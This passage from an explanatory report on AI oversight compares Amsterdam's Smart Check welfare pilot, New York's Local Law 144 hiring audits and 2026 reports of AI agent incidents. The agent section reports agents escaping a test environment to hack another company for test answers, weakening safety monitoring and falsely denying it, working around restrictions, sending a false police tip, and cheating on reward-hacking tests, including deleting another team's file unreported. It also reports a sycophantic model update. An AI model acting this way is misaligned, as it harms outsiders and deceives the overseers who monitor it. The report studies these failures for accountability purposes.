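- Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, the reverse of the first test.

The excess flags plausibly came from the training data. More than half of the past cases used for training had needed investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate the risk of an ordinary applicant. The city could have dealt with this by raising the 0.56 cut-off. Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction.

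Some of the change may have been chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the men and 14.6 per cent of the women, which is 22 per cent more. A model that treated both sexes alike would still produce a gap at least that large in about one pilot in eight. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of testing, and said the city could not say definitely that the model was not discriminating.

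Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for Amsterdam's social policy, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the safeguards fail or work?

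De Zwart considers Smart Check a failure of responsible AI. The city had tested for bias, assessed the effect on human rights and consulted experts, and in his view it used all this to continue with a fundamentally bad idea. The approvals did not predict how the pilot would turn out. The people most likely to suffer from mistakes had objected more than a year before it began, but the city went ahead and investigated some real applicants whom the system had wrongly flagged.

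The safeguards also largely worked as their supporters hope. The first test found a serious bias before it could hurt anyone. The pilot was small, the city measured its results by group, and an official with the authority to stop it did. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

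The two readings are mostly about different safeguards. The approvals and consultations were weak evidence that the model would work, but the pilot gave strong enough evidence to drop the model. The readable model helped outsiders understand the scores, but a list of 15 contributions could not show a difference between women and men because sex was not an input. A management standard would mainly have required risk assessments and records that the city already had. A record of outcomes, kept separately for each group, caught the failure and was the only one of the four approaches that could have.

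Welfare checks were still not fair after Amsterdam cancelled the model, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that many of de Zwart's objections apply to it too.

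The journalists' figures are also limited. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran their code on its own computers and returned only totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports found no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely matched the city's internal reports.

### New York City's law on hiring software

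Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has assessed it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law requires much less than news reports suggested in 2023, when they described it as making companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist", according to Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing the Audits*.

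The auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, the share of that group's candidates whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. In an example in the city's rules, a tool selects 52 per cent of white candidates and 44 per cent of black candidates, so the impact ratio for black candidates is 0.84. Auditors must calculate these figures for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law does not require figures for age or disability.

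Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply with the law by publishing that figure, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

If the bank applied this measure to its new credit model, the ratio would be 0.75, because 60 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B avoid a flag. But a model that flagged people at random would have a ratio of about 1, since the measure doesn't depend on whether the model flags the right people. A good ratio can also hide a difference that matters. For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of the men and half of the women do, the ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top ten candidates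 and nine of them are men.

### How many employers published an audit?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The searches and a follow-up survey turned up 18 employers with a published audit and 13 with a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

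These low numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies could use identical software and only one of them need an audit, because it gave the software's score more weight than any other criterion. Outsiders cannot see how much weight a company gives a score, so they cannot tell a company that ignores the law from one the law does not cover. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

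The published audits mostly looked good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios collected from them were below 0.8. In a related study, however, people who work in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer may have good reason to keep a bad result private. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more.

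Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find that were published up to November 2024. In this larger set, 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. That is compatible with the earlier finding, because an audit can contain more than a dozen ratios and is included in the 53 per cent if just one of them is below 0.8.

Gerchick and colleagues also found that the figures were often unreliable. In 83 per cent of audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some candidates. Depending on who those candidates were, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is an extreme bound, since it assumes that all the candidates with missing details belonged to one group. If they resembled the candidates whose details were known, the figure would be 28 per cent. Some auditors did not use real candidates, and at least one produced the scores with a random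 number generator, so those scores did not measure how the tool treats people.

Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or no data on its own hiring. Such an audit is especially misleading when employers set different cut-offs, because the same scores can then produce very different selection rates.

### Who enforced it?

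The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. On its official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit. But a rejected candidate usually cannot know that a tool was involved unless the employer gave the notice the law requires.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

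The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of the published audits of 32 companies. They found at least 17 possible violations where the department had found one problem. The possible violations involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the data they used. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Secrecy had little to do with the failure, because the audits were public and the department had already looked at them.

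The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of published audits, and checks on whether employers renew them each year. It refused to look routinely for violations without first receiving a complaint, or to find out why it receives so few complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the firm would probably gain from stricter enforcement.

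The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a further study and a published report on how algorithmic tools affect employees.

Local Law 144 went further than most ethics guidelines by turning a principle into a requirement with a metric and an outside auditor, but the city still could not tell from this whether hiring had become fairer. It could have learned more about outcomes by collecting every audit in one place and inspecting a random sample of employers, including those that claimed the law did not apply to them. Explanations of individual rejections would have added little, because a candidate who learns why she was rejected still cannot see how the tool treated everyone else.

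### AI agents in 2026

An AI agent can cause harm directly, without an official acting on its output. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents left the controlled environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

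By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to *Fortune*. Most dated from May or June. In one June case, an agent gained access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. On 20 October, OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

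Anthropic published a similar report on 9 October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sites run by American government agencies, during tests and in the company's own work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam, but Anthropic did not contact them for about two months. The company judged the overall impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal tests.

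These reports show what can go wrong but not how often. A company that runs more agents, or looks harder for problems, will have more to report. Comparing developers requires giving their agents the same tasks. The security company Gray Swan began publishing comparisons of this kind on 1 December 2026.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that makes a task look finished or breaks a rule to finish it. The test has 25 scenarios built from ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and ended the task without reporting the deletion. The table gives the results for seven of the 20 models.

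| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures are averages over scenarios where cheating is possible, so they do not mean that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats on 63 per cent of the jobs customers give it. They are more useful for comparing models. A bank choosing an agent to check applicants' incomes would have good reason to prefer one from the top of the table, but would still need to test that agent on its own files.

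Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already measured cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. In July it found that all five models it examined had tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, as 茄子 (2026) reports in *最新安全评估报告*. The institute used a language model to search the records of each run, and warns that the true rates may be higher because this monitor could miss cases. The agents did not always admit cheating when asked, and reading their written reasoning also missed some cases.

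### What the certificates and principles covered

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers its management of AI and sets no limit on how often an agent may cheat, so neither the October incidents nor a rate of 4.1 per cent shows that the auditors made a mistake. The standard does require a certified company to respond when something goes wrong, and cutting off internet access during tests is the kind of response good management should produce. The two-month delay in telling the police looks worse, but to judge it an auditor would have to know what the company's procedures required.

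The table also shows that a customer can learn little about a particular model from evidence about the company that made it. The rates for the three Google DeepMind models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, and a customer who knew only that the developer was well managed could not have guessed which to avoid.

Published principles apply more directly to conduct. Under Claude's constitution, the model should be honest and support human oversight, and a false tip to the police plainly conflicts with honesty. The principle makes it easy to say afterwards that the agent behaved badly, but it gave the police no way of knowing beforehand that this might happen.

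A record of behaviour was the most promising of the four approaches here, provided somebody reviewed it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the research organisation METR, collects cases of agents exceeding their instructions or deceiving users. No agent in these cases had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. OpenAI's October cases are less reassuring, because those agents interfered with the monitoring. A reputation based on customers' ratings would be weaker still, because a customer who doesn't notice an agent's shortcut will give the agent a good rating.

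### A fault caught after release

Monitoring has sometimes worked well. In one of AISI's tests, a faulty set-up made the task impossible. The AI agent kept trying and ran code that contacted an internet service outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, and the institute then strengthened its safeguards.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. After the release, the company found that the new version flattered people, agreed with them too readily and sometimes encouraged bad decisions. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the results of its pre-release tests had looked good and that people in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the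 release measured sycophancy.

OpenAI watched users' reactions over the following weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It later said it would test for sycophancy before future releases.

OpenAI quickly corrected a fault that its own tests had missed, although a very large number of people used the flawed version in the meantime. The correction depended on users being able to see the fault. Anyone could notice that ChatGPT had praised a terrible business plan and post the conversation online. But a woman whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could not have known that this was less likely to happen to men. Amsterdam found that pattern only because it investigated the flagged cases and counted the results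 for each group.

### What the cases share and where they differ

| Case | Checks before use | What revealed the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Bias tests, expert reviews, consultation | Results of the pilot, counted by group | The city stopped within months |
| Local Law 144 | Yearly audits of selection rates | Outside researchers and state auditors | The department promised better enforcement |
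| AI agents | Developers' own tests | Developers' investigations and outside tests | New restrictions and public reports |
| GPT-4o update | Developer's tests and a small trial | Users' reactions | OpenAI restored the old version within days |

In each case the system was genuinely checked before use, but the checks covered less than what people cared about. Amsterdam's developers showed that they could equalise wrongful flags between two groups in old data, while applicants needed fair treatment in 2023. New York's auditors calculated selection rates only for the employers that came forward. OpenAI's testers correctly found that people liked the new GPT-4o, but its appeal was part of the problem.

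The cases differ most in what happened once somebody had the evidence. Groot Wassink could end the pilot and had political reasons to do so, because he expected other parties to criticise him if he continued. New York's law requires impact ratios to be published but does not require anybody to act on a low one. The AI developers could act at once, but they also decided what to disclose and when, and the Australian government waited about three months.

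Stopping a system was also easier when something else could take over its work. Amsterdam still had its caseworkers, and OpenAI still had the previous version of GPT-4o. A bank that had dismissed its loan officers and deleted its old scorecard would find it much harder to switch off a faulty model, even with strong evidence that it should.
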